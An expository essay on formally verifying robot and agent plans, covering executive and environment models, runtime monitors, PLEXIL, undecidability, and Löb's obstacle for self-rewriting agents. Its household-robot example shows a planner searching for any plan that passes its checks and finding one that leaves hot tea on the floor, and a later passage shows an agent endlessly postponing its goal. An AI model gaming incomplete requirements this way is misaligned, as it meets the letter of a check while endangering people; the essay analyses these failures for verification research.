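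The deadlock never occurred in over 300 hours of system-level testing, but it occurred in flight after about 20. Even if conditions in flight had matched those in the tests, 300 hours without a deadlock would only have ruled out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than about one per 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a deadlock in the first 20 hours is 18%. Conditions in flight were also different. The testers had no control over the order in which concurrent tasks take their steps, which depends on the operating system and on whatever else is running. A model checker tries every order that the model allows.

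Testers also can't try out a plan that the planner hasn't written yet, and that plan may combine tasks in a way no tested plan did.

An onboard monitoring program could have detected that the executive had stopped, as the team on the ground did, but the experiment would still have halted.

### Failures that nobody has specified

A more serious objection is that, with some exceptions, a checker can find only what someone has told it to look for. SPIN looks for deadlocks by default, because a program in which every task waits for ever is almost always a mistake. But no general rule covers spilled tea, so someone has to specify that the cup must stay full.

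For example, the Remote Agent's fifth error made the program do work twice, which neither of the two requirements prohibits. The researchers could recognise this as a flaw because they knew what the program was for. An onboard checker that looked only for violations of those requirements would not have reported it.

Bell's robot shows that wasteful behaviour can pass a check. Its learned route avoided every failure at the two doorways but averaged 124 seconds, while the planner's route averaged 116, including its failures and recoveries. Bell notes that as long as the robot has plenty of power, the executive will take a much longer route to avoid a few failures it could easily have recovered from. The power check doesn't prevent this because it doesn't limit time.

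The result can also be dangerous. Suppose the household robot's plan must keep the cup full, avoid hitting anybody, and get the tea to the table within ten minutes. The reflexive check finds that the robot might get stuck in the hall and spin while holding the cup, so the planner adds a step: if the robot gets stuck, it puts the cup on the floor, frees itself, and picks the cup up again. The new plan passes because it meets all three requirements, but it may leave a cup of hot tea on the floor of a hall where a child is playing.

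The designer can add a requirement that hot drinks stay out of a child's reach, which rules out the floor but not other places nobody thought of, such as on top of a warm laptop. The check itself makes such cases more likely because it makes the planner search for any plan that will pass. The original plan didn't put the tea on the floor; the planner came up with that during this search. A planner that searches hard enough may well find other undesirable plans that the requirements don't rule out.

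## When the executive model is wrong

Even with a complete set of requirements, a plan that passes its check may not be safe, because the check examines models and the robot acts in a real living room. The planner can show that the modelled robot never spills the modelled tea. Whether this holds for the real tea depends on three premises:

1. The executive model allows every behaviour of the real executive.
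2. The environment model allows every behaviour of the world.
3. The two models together satisfy the safety property.

If all three are true, the real system satisfies the property as well. Whatever happens in the living room must be something that both the real executive and the real world can do. The combined model therefore allows it too, and nothing that the combined model allows violates the property. In symbols, let E and W be the behaviours possible for the real executive and the real world, E′ and W′ the behaviours that their models allow, and S the safe behaviours. Then

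E ∩ W ⊆ E′ ∩ W′ ⊆ S.

The check establishes only that E′ ∩ W′ ⊆ S, which a model checker can settle by search if it has no bugs. The premises about the executive and the world relate a formal description to a physical thing, so searching the description can't settle them. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) state in *ModelPlex* that any model of a physical system necessarily deviates from the real world.

Engineers can usually say more about the executive than about the world, because they can read the executive's code but have no such description of events like a child stepping out in front of the robot. However, the executive's timing also depends on its processor and operating system.

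If a premise is false, the check is no longer a reason to trust the plan, though the plan may still be safe. The premises need to hold only for the plan being checked, so an error in the model of the arm doesn't invalidate the check for a trip that doesn't use the arm.

The guarantee covers requirements that every behaviour must meet, such as "the cup never spills", but not the claim that a plan can reach its goal. One successful path in the model is enough to support that claim, and the real robot may be unable to follow that path.

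### Models that allow too much or too little

Suppose the household robot waits the first time it gets stuck on a trip, backs up the second time, and spins the third time. Only the spin spills the tea. The planner can choose between the hall, where the robot can get stuck at most twice, and the back corridor, where it can get stuck three times. The hall is therefore safe and the corridor isn't. Three different executive models give these results:

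| Executive model | Hall | Back corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Exact: waits, then backs up, then spins | Passes | Fails |
| Allows too much: does any of the three at any time | Fails (false alarm) | Fails |
| Allows too little: waits or backs up, but never spins | Passes | Passes (missed failure) |

The model that allows too much satisfies the first premise, so any plan that passes is safe if the environment model is also right. But it makes the planner reject the hall or waste time fitting a lid. The model that allows too little gives the right answer for the hall, but that doesn't show the model is correct, because it would pass any route.

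Fidelity is how closely a model's possible behaviours match those of the real system. Perfect fidelity would prevent both kinds of error, but safety only requires that the model include everything the real system can do. An engineer who is unsure whether a behaviour is possible should therefore include it. Coarse models are also easier to build. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, point out that models of physical systems often omit complex decision-making and treat every possible decision as a free choice. The model then contains states that the real system's decision-making would rule out.

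Many models exclude some of the executive's possible behavior because they specify a time too precisely. In the earlier example of the robot and the child, the robot reads its sensor once a second and needs at most 1.4 seconds to stop, while the collision takes 1.5. If the loop occasionally takes 1.1 seconds because the processor is busy, the robot may need 1.5 seconds to stop and can hit the child. The checker would miss this collision if the model fixed the loop time at exactly one second, but would find it if the model allowed any time up to 1.1 seconds.

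### Simple executives and exact plan languages

CIRCA's developers made the first premise easier to satisfy by giving the executive very little to do. Its actions can still fail, since the executive may run its loop perfectly and send "gear down" to landing gear that is jammed. *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States* (Atkins and Durfee, 1997) describes a version in which the planner assumes that an action has its listed effects once the executive starts it. To model an action that may fail, an engineer sometimes has to add a separate event that immediately undoes the action's effects.

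Another approach keeps a richer executive but defines its plan language exactly. NASA developed the Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL) for spacecraft, and engineers have used it on rovers and a prototype Mars drill. A PLEXIL plan is a hierarchy of nodes that can send commands, change variables or group other nodes. Conditions determine when each node starts, ends, repeats or fails.

The PLEXIL documentation gives the exact semantics for a small core language, into which all other constructs translate. The semantics consists of five relations, each of which builds on the one before:

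- The atomic relation describes how one node changes state. It has 42 rules, with priorities to decide which rule applies.
- The micro relation applies these rules to all the affected nodes at once.
- The quiescence relation repeats this until nothing more can change.
- The macro relation covers one exchange with the outside world.
- The execution relation covers a given number of such exchanges.

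For instance, four rules govern a node that is changing a variable. If a condition that must stay true for one of its parent nodes has become false, the node finishes as a failure and the variable becomes "unknown". This rule takes priority over the one for success, so the node fails even if its own work is complete. A planner's usual list of preconditions and effects would not show whether the node succeeds or fails in such a case.

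Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu set up this stack of relations so that they could study properties of the language, including determinism, which means that the same plan and the same events always produce the same behaviour. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed this property and several others. Dowek, Muñoz and Rocha (2010), in *Rewriting Logic Semantics of a Plan Execution Language*, then wrote the semantics in a form that a computer could run, in about 1,000 lines, and tried it on a wide variety of plans. They found two faults in the design of the language:

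- Changes to variables could take effect one after another, although PLEXIL is supposed to make them simultaneously. Suppose x is 1 and y is 2, and a plan sets x to y and y to x. Simultaneous changes swap the values, but if x changes first, both end up as 2.
- Some plans could go into an infinite loop when a group of nodes finished a repetition, because the specification left out details.

The proofs had not revealed either fault, and both faults were consistent with them. A language that always makes its changes in the same wrong order is still deterministic. Dowek and colleagues supplied corrections, which the PLEXIL designers adopted.

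More faults turned up later. According to Whalen (2014), researchers had by then checked the formal definitions extensively, including for termination and for simultaneous changes. *Analysis and testing of PLEXIL plans* (2014) describes a tool for exploring plans systematically, which exposed two further bugs. The definition of "if/then/else" could deadlock a plan, and a fault in the core language could crash the executive. Formalising a language gives its designers something definite to test, but it doesn't guarantee that the language means what they intended.

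The semantics also describes what an executive should do, which may differ from what the program on the spacecraft does. Dowek and colleagues intended their version as a benchmark, so that engineers could run the same plan on it and on NASA's executive and compare the results. This only checks the plans they run. PLEXIL's semantics also assumes that the executive reacts to events instantly, which no real computer can do. An agent could use such a model to predict which recovery its executive will choose, but not whether the executive will respond in time to prevent a collision.

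### Checking the program that will run

An engineer who writes a separate model of an agent may make mistakes when translating the program into the model. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) avoids this translation by checking the agent's own program. It runs the program on a special version of the Java virtual machine, which can return to any point where something else could have happened and try the alternative. AJPF can also read the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions at each point.

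The program still needs input from the world. Dennis and colleagues work out from the code what the agent could perceive, and supply those perceptions in every combination. They try to prove that the agent never believes something bad has happened, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. This makes the search much smaller, and it limits the guarantee to the agent's decisions. A household robot that can't detect spills would satisfy "the robot never believes that it has spilled the tea" even if it had spilled the tea.

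Dennis and colleagues add explicit assumptions to draw conclusions about the world. In one example, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person trapped in rubble. They used AJPF to show that if the robot never believes it can see the person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. From this, they could prove that the robot finds the person if its sensors and motors work correctly and the person stays still. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the person might always be in a different square from the robot.

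They also checked a program for satellites that move into formation. Each satellite has three thrusters, and each thruster has a spare fuel line. The results for a satellite assigned to the middle of a line were:

| What the satellite will eventually believe | Assumptions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is holding its position | Planning works, plans succeed, and no thruster breaks | 33 | 10 s |
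| It is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | Planning works; any thruster may break | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
| It is holding its position | Planning works, plans succeed, and only one thruster may break, which the spare line always fixes | 2,890 | 7 min |

Dennis and colleagues could not extend the last result to all three thrusters because the search became too large. They admit that nobody can guarantee a plan will succeed, and suggest combining such results with probabilities. But anyone reading the theorem can see the assumption, which might be hidden in the code of a hand-written model of the world.

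The check with AJPF found faults that testing had missed. The developers had already tested the program in simulation, using a second program to break the hardware at chosen moments, and on physical test satellites that testers could push off course. The faults arose when information changed very quickly. For example, another thruster might be reported broken after the satellite had already abandoned a manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster might break again. The developers added plans to handle these cases.

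To limit the search, Dennis and colleagues assume that reasoning takes no time and that perceptions change only when the agent acts. The search therefore misses any event that arrives while the agent is reasoning. This omission matters particularly for executives. The Remote Agent stopped because a signal arrived in such a gap, after it checked a counter and before it went to sleep.

AJPF is also a pre-mission tool. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes that an agent could use its own program as a model during a mission. In its example, an inspector asks a rover in a nuclear waste store why it can't go to a certain waypoint. The agent runs the instruction through its own reasoning without moving, and reports that the waypoint is too close to a drum. This would use the same decision-making code as a real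 run, but it would show only what the agent would decide from its present beliefs, not what would happen if the rover moved.

### Running the verified model

An engineer can prevent mismatches between an executive's program and its model by using the model as the program. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) does this for software that adjusts a running system, such as a network of wireless security sensors in a university building. The adjusting software monitors the network, analyses the readings, plans a change and carries it out. Engineers write this software as timed automata and check them before deployment. They can check, for example, that once the planner has composed a plan, the executor eventually carries it out. A program called an execution engine then runs the automata directly, so nobody has to turn them into ordinary code.

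The first premise now depends on the engine. If the engine follows the rules for timed automata, the software behaves as the checked model allows. This is an improvement because engineers can test one engine thoroughly and use it for many models, although a bug in the engine would affect all of them.

ActivFORMS chooses new settings for a network by simulating the options with models of the network and its surroundings. Weyns and Iftikhar acknowledge that the choice is only as good as those models, so they recommend testing or simulating the whole system as well. Their method is meant for surroundings that change much more slowly than the software can respond, and they exclude real-time systems. It would suit a robot that reconsiders its delivery schedule every few minutes, but it would not suit emergency braking when a child steps in front of the robot.

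### Monitoring whether the model still holds

A runtime monitor can check for a failed premise. ModelPlex generates such monitors from a verified model and proves each one correct. The monitor tests whether the model could have moved between two successive states of the real system. As long as it could, the safety result applies to that system.

For the household robot, suppose the model says that an obstacle in view stays where it is, that the robot drives at no more than half a metre per second, and that readings are at most a second apart. If d is the distance at one reading, d⁺ the distance at the next, and t the time between them in seconds, a suitable monitor is

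t ≤ 1 and d⁺ ≥ d − 0.5t.

If the distance falls from 2 metres to 1.4 in one second, the monitor reports a violation, because the model allows a fall of at most 0.5 metres. The monitor can't determine whether the child is walking towards the robot, the wheels are turning too fast, or the sensor has misread the distance.

The robot's options depend on whether the problem has already had a physical effect. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that a system can recover by switching to a safe fallback if it can still discard or undo the action that caused the violation, such as a wrong command that hasn't yet reached the motors. This would help when the model's list of recoveries is outdated. If the list omits the spin, a monitor between the executive and the motors can block the command and make the robot stand still. The tea then stays in the cup,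 even though the plan passed a check against an incomplete model. But if the wheels are turning too fast, the robot has already moved by the time the monitor detects the error.

A correct monitor may still give wrong results on a computer, because ModelPlex's formulas use exact real numbers and computers normally round them. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. A reading right on the limit could therefore pass or fail by mistake. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a tool called VeriPhy solves this problem by generating executable programs from verified models, with a proof that each program is faithful to its model.

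### When the robot is in a state it didn't plan for

An agent that discovers that its model is wrong still has to do something. CIRCA's executive runs only the tests in its plan, so it won't notice an unexpected state unless the planner has told it to look for one. Atkins and Durfee extended the planner to add such tests. They look for three kinds of state:

- **Dead end:** the plan keeps the system safe but can't reach the goal.
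- **Removed:** the planner knew the state was possible, but left it out because the executive didn't have time for every reaction.
- **Imminent failure:** the model says that the state can lead directly to failure, but also that the system can never reach it.

If the system is in an imminent-failure state that the planner did not deliberately leave out, the model must be wrong. To find these states, the planner lists every state from which some known process leads straight to failure and removes the ones it considers reachable. A learning algorithm then finds a small set of sensor tests that separates the remaining states from the reachable ones. If such a test succeeds during execution, the executive sends the current state to the planner. The old plan keeps running during replanning, so the planner finds every state the system could be in when the new plan is ready and writes a plan that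 covers them all.

Atkins and Durfee tried this in a flight simulator, where an aircraft's landing gear retracted unexpectedly on its final approach. In two runs without the tests, the aircraft crashed. In five runs with them, it landed safely four times. In the other run, it had no working way to lower the gear and circled until it ran out of fuel. The most relevant run used a model in which the gear could never retract by itself. The model still specified that descending with the gear up would end in a crash, so the planner had included a test for that state. The executive detected it, and the aircraft flew around again, lowered its gear and landed.

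The method can handle only certain kinds of error in the model. This model included the position of the landing gear and the fact that landing without it is fatal. If it had left out the gear, no test could have referred to it. The planner uses the same faulty model to write the new plan, and Atkins and Durfee assume that it contains no other errors. They also assume that the aircraft has enough height and distance left for the planner to finish before the aircraft crashes.

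Extra tests also take time. With more than one extra pair, the six-pair loop in the Cassini example would respond too slowly to a broken unit, unless the scheduler repeated the test for that unit. A designer may therefore have to choose between reacting quickly to expected failures and looking for unexpected ones.

### Software updates and worn brakes

Some models are accurate when the robot leaves the factory but become false later. The easiest change to detect is a software update. The agent can store a fingerprint of the executive's program with the model, and stop relying on the model if the program's fingerprint changes. The fingerprint must also cover lower layers such as the navigation software, since an update there could add a spin without changing the executive. ActivFORMS handles updates more directly. It runs the verified model as the program, so engineers update both when they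 replace the model in the running system.

Physical wear can make the model wrong without changing any file. Suppose the household robot's brakes used to stop it in 0.3 seconds and now take 0.4. The worst case then rises from 1.4 seconds to 1.5, and the robot can hit the child. The executive still follows its rules exactly, and the plan still passes when checked against the old model.

Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, propose a general method for such situations, which they call the metacognitive loop. It is meant to cope with any change that affects performance, whether in the world or in the system itself, and it has three steps:

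1. **Note** that something is wrong. The agent records what it expects and when. If an observation contradicts an expectation, the agent registers an anomaly.
2. **Assess** the anomaly by comparing it with a list of known types, each with possible responses.
3. **Guide** a response into place. If no type matches, the agent can ask for help, use trial and error, postpone the task, give up or ignore the problem.

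The agent keeps checking whether its response is working, and it treats too much time without progress as another anomaly. Anderson and Perlis mention an entry in a DARPA race for driverless vehicles that kept trying to drive through a fence it couldn't see. An expectation of forward motion would have been enough to reveal the problem, even if the vehicle never discovered the fence.

They tested the idea on programs that learn by trial and error. Each program took 10,000 steps on an eight-by-eight grid with rewards in two opposite corners, and then the values of the rewards changed. The bigger the change, the worse the ordinary programs did afterwards. A simple version of the loop, which discarded everything the program had learned once three expectations had been violated, did better than the ordinary programs when the change was large. A more selective version, which could also make small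 adjustments or do nothing, did best overall, although it did less well with medium-sized changes. The tests changed the world rather than the learner, so they are only indirect evidence that the loop would cope with wear.

The loop could also keep an executive model up to date. The household robot expects to stop within 0.3 seconds, measures 0.4 seconds, and updates its model. The next check finds the collision, so the planner tries a speed of 0.4 metres per second. The robot then takes almost 1.9 seconds to cover the 75 centimetres to the child, and the plan passes again.

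The model needs the longest time the brakes could ever take, so the robot should not simply copy the measurement into it. A few stops at 0.4 seconds don't rule out one at 0.6 on a wet floor. At the lower speed, the plan would still work if the brakes took 0.6 seconds, since the worst case would be 1.7 seconds, but it would fail if they took 0.8.

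## What a system can compute and prove about itself

Even if its models are right in every detail, the household robot still has to finish its check in time to use the result. If its executive can run any program, no checker can answer every question about what the executive will do. If the model has to include the checker itself, even unlimited computing time doesn't help.

### The cost of checking a finite executive

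If the combined model has finitely many states, a model checker always finishes in principle. It keeps a list of the states it has reached, adds the states that can follow them, and stops when it finds no new ones. But the list can get very long. A model with 30 yes-or-no features, such as "the door is open" or "the arm is folded", has up to 2³⁰ states, which is about a billion. A checker that examines a million states per second would take about 18 minutes to examine that many. Ten more features can raise this to nearly 13 days.

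These figures leave out clocks. A clock can take infinitely many values, but the search still ends because the model compares clocks only with whole numbers. In the machine for the robot and the child, the largest of these is 24 if the robot reads its sensor every two seconds. The clock values 7.2 and 7.9 satisfy the same conditions, so the checker can treat them as one case. It only has to distinguish the 25 whole numbers from 0 to 24, the 24 gaps between them, and everything above 24, which makes 50 cases.

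With several clocks, it also matters which clock will reach its next whole number first. A standard upper bound on the number of cases for n clocks is

n! × 2ⁿ × (2c₁ + 2) × … × (2cₙ + 2),

where c₁ to cₙ are the largest numbers that the model compares with each clock. The three clocks in the Cassini plan have limits of 1, 1,000 and 60, so the bound is about 47 million cases for every state of the automaton.

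Rajeev Alur and David Dill, who introduced timed automata in the early 1990s, proved that deciding whether such an automaton can reach a given state is PSPACE-complete. The problem can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the model's description, and it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable within such a bound. No known method solves PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

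Checking a plan often takes far less time than the worst case. Modern checkers merge many clock cases into one, and CIRCA's shortcut for repeated reactions can also save a lot of time. But an agent can't tell beforehand whether its next plan will be easy to check. CIRCA also has to find the plan. If 20 states each allow four actions, there are 4²⁰ possible plans, or about a trillion, and CIRCA uses counterexamples to avoid trying most of them.

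### Deciding how long to plan

An aircraft keeps flying while its planner works, and a perfect plan for the attack phase is worthless if it arrives after the attack. MASA-CIRCA, a version of CIRCA for teams of agents, therefore has to decide what to plan for and how much time to spend on it. This is called deliberation scheduling. Musliner, Goldman and Krebsbach (2003), in *Deliberation Scheduling Strategies for Adaptive Mission Planning in Real-Time Environments*, describe how the mission planner does it:

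1. It lists the combinations of threats and goals that a plan for each phase could cover. Two threats and one goal give seven combinations. It ignores any that cover less than the plan it already has.
2. It estimates how long the Controller Synthesis Module would need for each combination. The estimates come from experiments that recorded how often the module finished within a given time.
3. It estimates how much the new plan would add to the expected payoff of the whole mission.
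4. It gives the module the most promising combination, passes the finished plan to the executive, and chooses again.

The developers flew three simulated aircraft through the same mission, each with a different rule for choosing what to plan next. An aircraft earned 20 points for completing takeoff, 4 for each later change of phase, and 200 for each of two targets. It might meet three types of missile in each of the last three phases. Planning the takeoff took less than a second, and the mission began as soon as that plan was ready, so nearly all the planning happened in the air. There wasn't enough time to plan for every threat and goal.

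| Rule for choosing the next planning problem | Result |
|---|---|
| The one that takes least time | Survived two missile attacks, but had no plan to destroy either target when it reached them |
| The one that adds most to the expected payoff | Lost to a missile in the attack phase |
| The same, but with later payoffs discounted | Survived and destroyed both targets |

The second aircraft had plenty of time to prepare for the missile that destroyed it, but spent that time planning for the valuable target in the following phase. Discounting corrects this by reducing the value of later payoffs. Suppose a defence for the attack phase adds 60 points and is needed in 40 seconds, while a plan for the later target adds 100 points and is needed in 160 seconds. Without discounting, the aircraft plans for the target first. With a discount of 1% per second, the defence is worth about 40 points and the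 target plan about 20, so the aircraft prepares its defence first and still has time to plan for the target.

This was only one mission, and the developers designed it to show the difference, so it is not much evidence of how often discounting helps. The aircraft also met only one of the three missile types, so the third aircraft did well partly because it had planned for the right one.

Deliberation scheduling makes checks fast enough by making the problem smaller, so a successful check applies only to the smaller problem. For example, if the mission planner leaves a missile out of the problem, CIRCA can verify the plan sooner, but only for a world without that missile.

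Scheduling also takes time. An agent that wanted to use its time perfectly would have to decide how long to spend deciding what to plan, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Musliner and colleagues note that some exact formulations lead to this infinite regress, and that the full ones are intractable. MASA-CIRCA avoids both problems with a rule that takes little computation and looks only one decision ahead.

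### Executives that can run any program

Many robots' executives run ordinary programs, with loops and as much memory as they ask for. For these, no algorithm can decide in every case even whether the program will eventually stop. The argument goes back to Alan Turing in 1936:

1. Suppose there is a checker that takes any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether the program eventually stops on that input.
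2. Write a new program, D, that takes the text of a program and asks the checker whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If the answer is yes, D loops for ever. If the answer is no, D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If the checker reports that D stops, D loops for ever. If the checker reports that D loops for ever, D stops.

The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist. Nor can a checker that always correctly predicts whether a program will spill the tea. If we add the instruction "tip the cup over" to the end of any program that doesn't touch the cup, the robot spills the tea exactly when the original program stops, so we could also use a perfect spill checker to determine which programs stop.

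Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. It doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains a command to spin. It also doesn't cover questions with a time limit, such as whether a program stops within a thousand steps, which a checker can answer by running the program for that many steps.

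A real robot has finite memory, so its executive has finitely many states and the theorems don't strictly apply. But even one kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits, and no checker could list them all.

Undecidability can also occur in models that look much simpler than a programming language. If an executive interrupts a task and resumes it later, a modeller might want to measure the task's running time with a clock that stops during the interruption. But once a timed automaton can pause even one clock, no algorithm can decide in general which states it can reach.

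### Golog programs that a checker can handle

Golog, the robot-control language that Hofmann uses, is undecidable in its full form. A Golog program can have loops and can reason about an unlimited number of objects. For example, it could control a robot that adds plates to two stacks, removes them, and checks whether a stack is empty. If the stacks can grow without limit, they work as counters, and two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program.

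A designer can make verification decidable by giving up some of this power. At least three kinds of restriction work:

- **The program deals with a fixed, finite set of objects.** For this case, Hofmann proves that an algorithm can always decide whether some controller will meet a set of timing constraints whatever the environment does, and can construct the controller if there is one.
- **The number of facts that hold at any one time has a fixed limit.** The number of objects can still be infinite. A robot that keeps track of at most five cups can come across new ones for years.
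- **Each action changes only the objects it names.** "Put this cup on that table" qualifies, but "carry the tray" doesn't, because it moves whatever happens to be on the tray. This restriction works only together with limits on the logic that describes the world and on how the program picks objects.

A decidable problem can still require too much computation to solve in practice. For the logic in which Hofmann writes timing constraints, the worst-case computation needed for a check grows faster with input size n than any fixed-height tower of powers of 2, such as 2ⁿ or 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. This helps explain why Hofmann's method for building controllers scales badly.

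### An agent that predicts itself

So far, the checker has been separate from the system it checks. Now suppose the household robot tries to predict whether it will take the hall or the back corridor, but a designer has programmed it to take whichever route it doesn't predict. Even with a perfect description of its own program and unlimited time, the robot can't make a correct prediction, because predicting either route makes it take the other.

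This is the halting argument again, with a robot in place of D, and it also applies when time is finite. Suppose the robot runs a predictor that takes 10 seconds, waits for the answer, and sets off on the other route after 11 seconds. The predictor is wrong about this robot, but a separate computer given 20 seconds could simulate the robot and the predictor together and get the right answer. In general, for any time limit, there are programs that run slightly longer than the limit and that no predictor can get right within it. So the problem arises even when everything is finite and decidable.

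The robot could have a complete description of itself. A program can contain its own text, much as Doyle's interpreter was to have a description of itself in its own language. The difficulty is in predicting what that text will do before running it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) counts this among the obstacles for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent has to fit its models inside that world and treat itself as one more physical thing in it.

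An agent can still examine its own reasoning if it leaves out detail. *Towards a Formal Model of Recursive Self-Reflection* (Jantsch, 2019) sketches a system that can pick out any of its parts and analyse it by simulation, self-assessment and abstraction. The system can also analyse this analysis, and so on for as many levels as its resources allow, though resources can limit this severely. If simulating one second of computation takes ten seconds, simulating that simulation takes 100, and a third level takes 1,000. Abstraction is therefore essential, but each level of abstraction makes the answer less exact.

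CIRCA doesn't have this problem because its planner models the executive and not itself, so no part of CIRCA has to predict its own output. The checker determines whether the system can fail if the executive runs plan A. If it can, the planner switches to plan B, but the switch doesn't make the result for plan A wrong. The executive also can't do the opposite of what the checker predicts, because it only runs its loop and doesn't receive the prediction.

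### When the executive can ask for a new plan

Self-reference returns when execution includes replanning, as in executives that call the planner whenever a step fails. If the household robot has such an executive and gets stuck, its next actions depend on a plan that doesn't exist yet, and that plan depends on a future check. A model of the executive therefore needs some stand-in for the missing plan and check.

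CIRCA does not model the contents of the next plan, because each plan keeps the system safe until the next one arrives. This approach works for an aircraft that can circle an airport, but it is harder to apply to a robot holding a door open with one arm and carrying a full cup with the other.

Another option is to assume that the planner might return any plan. The model then covers every possibility, including plans that pour the tea on the floor, so almost no plan would pass the check.

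The most useful assumption is that the planner will return only plans that have passed the check, and that such plans are safe. The robot then has to rely on its own checker, which is reasonable if the checker is a finite model checker. An engineer can prove by ordinary mathematics that the search algorithm is correct, and build the result into the model. The engineer's logic is much stronger than anything in the checker, so the checker doesn't have to prove its own correctness.

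Even justified trust in later plans can cause problems if it covers goals as well as safety. Suppose the robot must eventually deliver the tea, and the planner considers the plan "wait a minute, then make a new plan". If the model includes the assumption that the next plan will deliver the tea, waiting passes the check. A minute later, the robot is in the same situation, and waiting passes again. Because each check relies on the next one, the robot never delivers the tea. A designer can prevent this by adding a deadline, or by requiring every plan to include a way to deliver the tea without further planning.

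### Löb's theorem

An agent that is allowed to rewrite its own software faces a harder version of the same problem. Its checker may have to accept any mathematical proof that a change is safe. To approve a new version of itself that works the same way, the agent would need to know that whatever the new version proves is true. A theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955 severely limits this kind of trust.

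Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms with exact rules of proof, that includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. For any statement φ, write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can prove φ itself. This limit holds even if T is sound. To show why, we assume that T proves □φ → φ.

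1. There is a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then φ". In symbols, T proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ.
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L → φ, because the two are equivalent. T can also confirm that it has proved L, so it proves □L. From these two results it proves φ. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 2, this means that T proves □L → φ.
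4. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T can confirm this proof, so it proves □L. By step 3, it therefore proves φ.

Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. If T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

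### The suggester and the verifier

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 what this means for an agent that rewrites itself. They called the problem the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive it for a simple kind of agent with two parts. The suggester is clever, but nobody has to trust it. The verifier is simple and trustworthy. At each decision, the agent works as follows:

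1. The suggester receives the latest observation and a default action, such as doing nothing. It returns another action, with a proof in T that this action has at least as high an expected value as the default.
2. The verifier checks the proof.
3. If the proof is correct, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise, it takes the default.

If the theorems of T are true, this agent never does worse than its default. Suppose the suggester now proposes that the agent replace itself with a successor that has a better suggester but the same design. The agent would like to approve the successor by the argument that convinced its designers:

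1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will always take either its default action or an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. If the successor has proved that an action is at least as good, then it is.
3. So the successor never does worse than its default.
4. The successor's default is at least as good as the agent's own default, so the replacement is acceptable.

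The designers accept step 2 because they believe that T is sound, but the agent has to prove step 2 in T. If the successor also uses T, Löb's theorem applies, and T can prove the step only if it proves that every action is at least as good as the default, including tipping out the tea. Adding step 2 as a general axiom would make T inconsistent, because the axiom would cover every statement, including 0 = 1. The verifier could then accept a correct proof of anything. With the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC), the agent can't prove step 2, so it can't use this argument even for a successor that is obviously safe.

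Fallenstein and Soares also show that the obstacle protects the agent from a worse problem, which is putting off its goal forever. Suppose the agent's goal is for somebody to press a button, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice again. An agent that trusts its future self can reason that next time it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Doing nothing now therefore seems fine. The agent reasons the same way every time, so it never presses the button. This procrastination paradox has the same structure as the example of the tea that never arrives. An agent that uses ZFC can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button.

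The same obstacle affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine also has trouble comparing a rewrite with its default, which is to go on as the same Gödel machine. It can't rule out that it is inconsistent, and an inconsistent machine might accept any action, even the best one by accident. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

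### Weaker forms of trust

The simplest way around Löb's theorem is for each successor to use a weaker theory. T₀ is ZFC, and each theory Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus an axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify another in this way. Fallenstein and Soares don't find this very satisfactory, although a household robot with a few software updates a year could start from T₁₀₀ and be retired before it reached T₀.

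A second solution allows endless rewrites, but each theory trusts the next one's proofs only for statements of the form "at every time t, some property holds up to t", where a computer could check the claim for any particular t. This suits safety properties well. For example, "the cup never spills" means that for every t, the cup hasn't spilled by time t. "Somebody eventually presses the button" doesn't have this form, so this limited trust doesn't justify postponing the press forever.

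Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, report an attempt to build such an agent. The agent was meant to operate in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can build, inspect, program and destroy other robots, and to turn itself into a provably safe agent with the same design. They used a third solution, model polymorphism, which replaces the fixed numbers of the weakening theories with a variable. By 2017 they had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the suggester and verifier, and part of the proof that the design is correct.

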